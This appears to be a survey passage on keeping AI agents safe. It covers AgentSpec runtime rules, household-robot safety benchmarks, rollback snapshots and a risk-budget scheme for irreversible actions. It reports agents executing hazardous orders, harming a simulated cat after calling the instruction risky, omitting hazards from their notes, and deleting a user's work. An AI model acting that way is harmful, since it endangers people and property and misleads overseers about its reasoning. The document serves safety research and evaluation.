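*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler kind of rule with three parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. When an agent is about to transfer money, for example, one rule requires it to ask the user first if the recipient is not a family member. When a household robot is about to pour a liquid, another rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant.

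Formally, a rule consists of an event η, a set P of conditions and a sequence of responses. With *u* for the user's request and τ for the states and actions so far, the agent violates the rule when η occurs and

p(*u*, τ) is true for every p in P

The possible responses are to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. A rule that files must be on tape or disk would be triggered by a delete command and would check whether the tape lacks a copy. If it does, stopping the agent would resemble Weld and Etzioni's "refuse", and running a backup first would resemble "evade".

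AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after the agent observes a result, and when the agent declares its task finished. A check before each action suits a dont-disturb constraint, and a check at the end suits a restore constraint. If the softbot tried to finish with the mail file uncompressed, a rule could compress it. But if a rule halts a robot just after it lights a burner, the burner stays on.

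Each condition is a short piece of Python code that has to encode the knowledge a classical planner would find in its lists of effects. For example, a function that searches for "rm" will miss a program that deletes files by other means. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on program text could be more accurate, and suggest tracing how data moves through the program.

AgentSpec tests its rules on a household robot in ten categories of hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. But the people who wrote the rules had descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that AgentSpec blocks the hazards its rules cover. It doesn't show that people will think of every hazard. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while an average run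 took about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for an agent that wrote code.

The coding tests included 30 instructions to delete sensitive files. The agent ran no code in response to any of them, so they give no evidence about how well a deletion rule works.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, 96% of the cases these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. One rule banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant. Another did not flag the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

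### What household tests measure

The robot tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. Most of the hazardous tasks test whether an agent will obey a dangerous order, such as breaking a vase. Fifty longer tasks come with a safety condition, such as turning off a burner within two steps of turning it on. With GPT-4, the best of nine agent designs completed 70% of the longer tasks safely. The simulator can record that a vase is broken but not that something is wet, so a language model had to judge some of the plans.

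*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the order of events. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, each with a condition tied to a risky action. Some conditions are precautions that must hold before the action. For example, the robot has to wipe a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. A test of the final state alone would not catch a robot that wiped the plate afterwards. The other conditions require a remedy after the action, such as turning off the stove.

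Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, completed 79% of the tasks but only 43% safely. It met 91% of the conditions that applied after a risky action but only 30% of the precautions. When the prompt listed the conditions, it met every precaution, although its overall success fell to 66%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, applied the same idea to risks that arise from how objects are arranged. Moving a shelf, for example, may drop whatever stands on it. Let *g* be a safety condition, R(*g*) the risky action it belongs to, and *aₖ* the plan's *k*th action. A plan is safe if, for every *g* and *k*:

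if *aₖ* = R(*g*), then *g* holds in sₖ₋₁

This is a precondition, like those that compilers such as TCORE add to actions, but here it is used only to grade the agent. The table gives averages over three kinds of arrangement: one object supporting another, containing it or standing near it. The control tasks have different safety conditions.

| Model | Completed | Completed safely | Controls completed | Controls completed safely |
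|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% | 93% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 39% | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 27% | 93% | 81% |

Newer models have replaced these too. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) tested the current ones on 91 hazardous scenes. After every step, the simulator checks the scene's harm condition, such as "the burner is on and the tissue box is on it". None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the agent should refuse. Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without giving it control of the robot, and asked whether following the instructions would be risky.

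| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |

In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra called this risky when asked, but when it controlled the robot, it hit the cat despite planning to keep clear of it. Across the twelve models tested, the agents' notes mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard in 49% of the harmful runs. The notes were short and the agents wrote them after each choice of actions, so they may omit things the models had considered.

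The prompt for controlling the robot did not mention safety, so these scores show what the models do without being told to consider it. Models with a low reasoning setting used it. A reminder that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30% of runs. A checker with the harm condition written into it would not depend on the model to take the cat into account.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. An answer counts only if the model identifies the risk, chooses the right type of response and gives workable steps for handling it. The best model reported, Claude Opus 5.5, met this standard for 56% of single scenes and 62% of longer sequences.

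Safety tests for robots are still concentrated in simulated homes, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also covers websites and phones. GPT-5, an older model, completed 10% of its web tasks safely. In another 60%, it did something hazardous and failed to complete the task.

### What a software agent can take back

On a computer, the operator can also take snapshots in case a check fails. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment, and rolling back replaces the current contents with that copy. The operator doesn't have to list conditions or predict what an action will do. A recent snapshot would have saved the week of work that an agent deleted by mistake in August 2026, provided the agent couldn't also delete the snapshot.

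Rolling back also removes any edits that Sam has made to notes.tex since the snapshot, unless someone restores only the damaged files. And it leaves effects outside the copied system as they are:

| Effect | What remains after rolling back |
|---|---|
| the agent deleted a file | nothing, if the snapshot contains the file |
| the agent sent a message | the recipient still has it and may have acted on it |
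| the agent made a payment | the money is still in someone else's account |
| the agent published a password | anyone who saw it still knows it |

A rollback can even lead an agent to pay an invoice twice, because it restores the agent's records to a time when the invoice was unpaid. The record of payments therefore has to be kept somewhere that the rollback does not change.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses reversibility to decide which actions need control. The setting is insurance, and a contract lists the outside things that matter, such as ledgers, databases and messages to other people. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if it changes one of these, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change by itself. The contract sets the time and cost limits for reversal.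 Chen's examples include payments, emails and database writes, though a write that the agent can roll back at once would not meet this definition.

Each such action has a safe default, which the contract fixes in advance. Instead of sending an email the agent saves a draft, and instead of deleting a database table it logs the proposed deletion. The charge for an action *a* with default a₀ is the difference in risk between them:

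c(*a*) = ρ(loss after *a*) − ρ(loss after a₀)

Here ρ is a measure of risk that gives weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with a budget and may take an action only if a cautious estimate of its charge does not exceed the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the estimated charges are 3 for an email and 8 for a payment. Sending the email leaves 7, so the agent has to draft the payment for approval, ask a person or drop it. If, with probability 1 − δ, no estimate is below the actual charge, the total charge stays within the budget with at least that probability.

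Sending an email is sometimes safer than saving it as a draft. If the email warns of a gas leak, for example, people could die if it isn't sent. As long as whoever estimated the losses included the leak, the formula gives a negative number, which Chen treats as a charge of zero, so the agent can send the warning.
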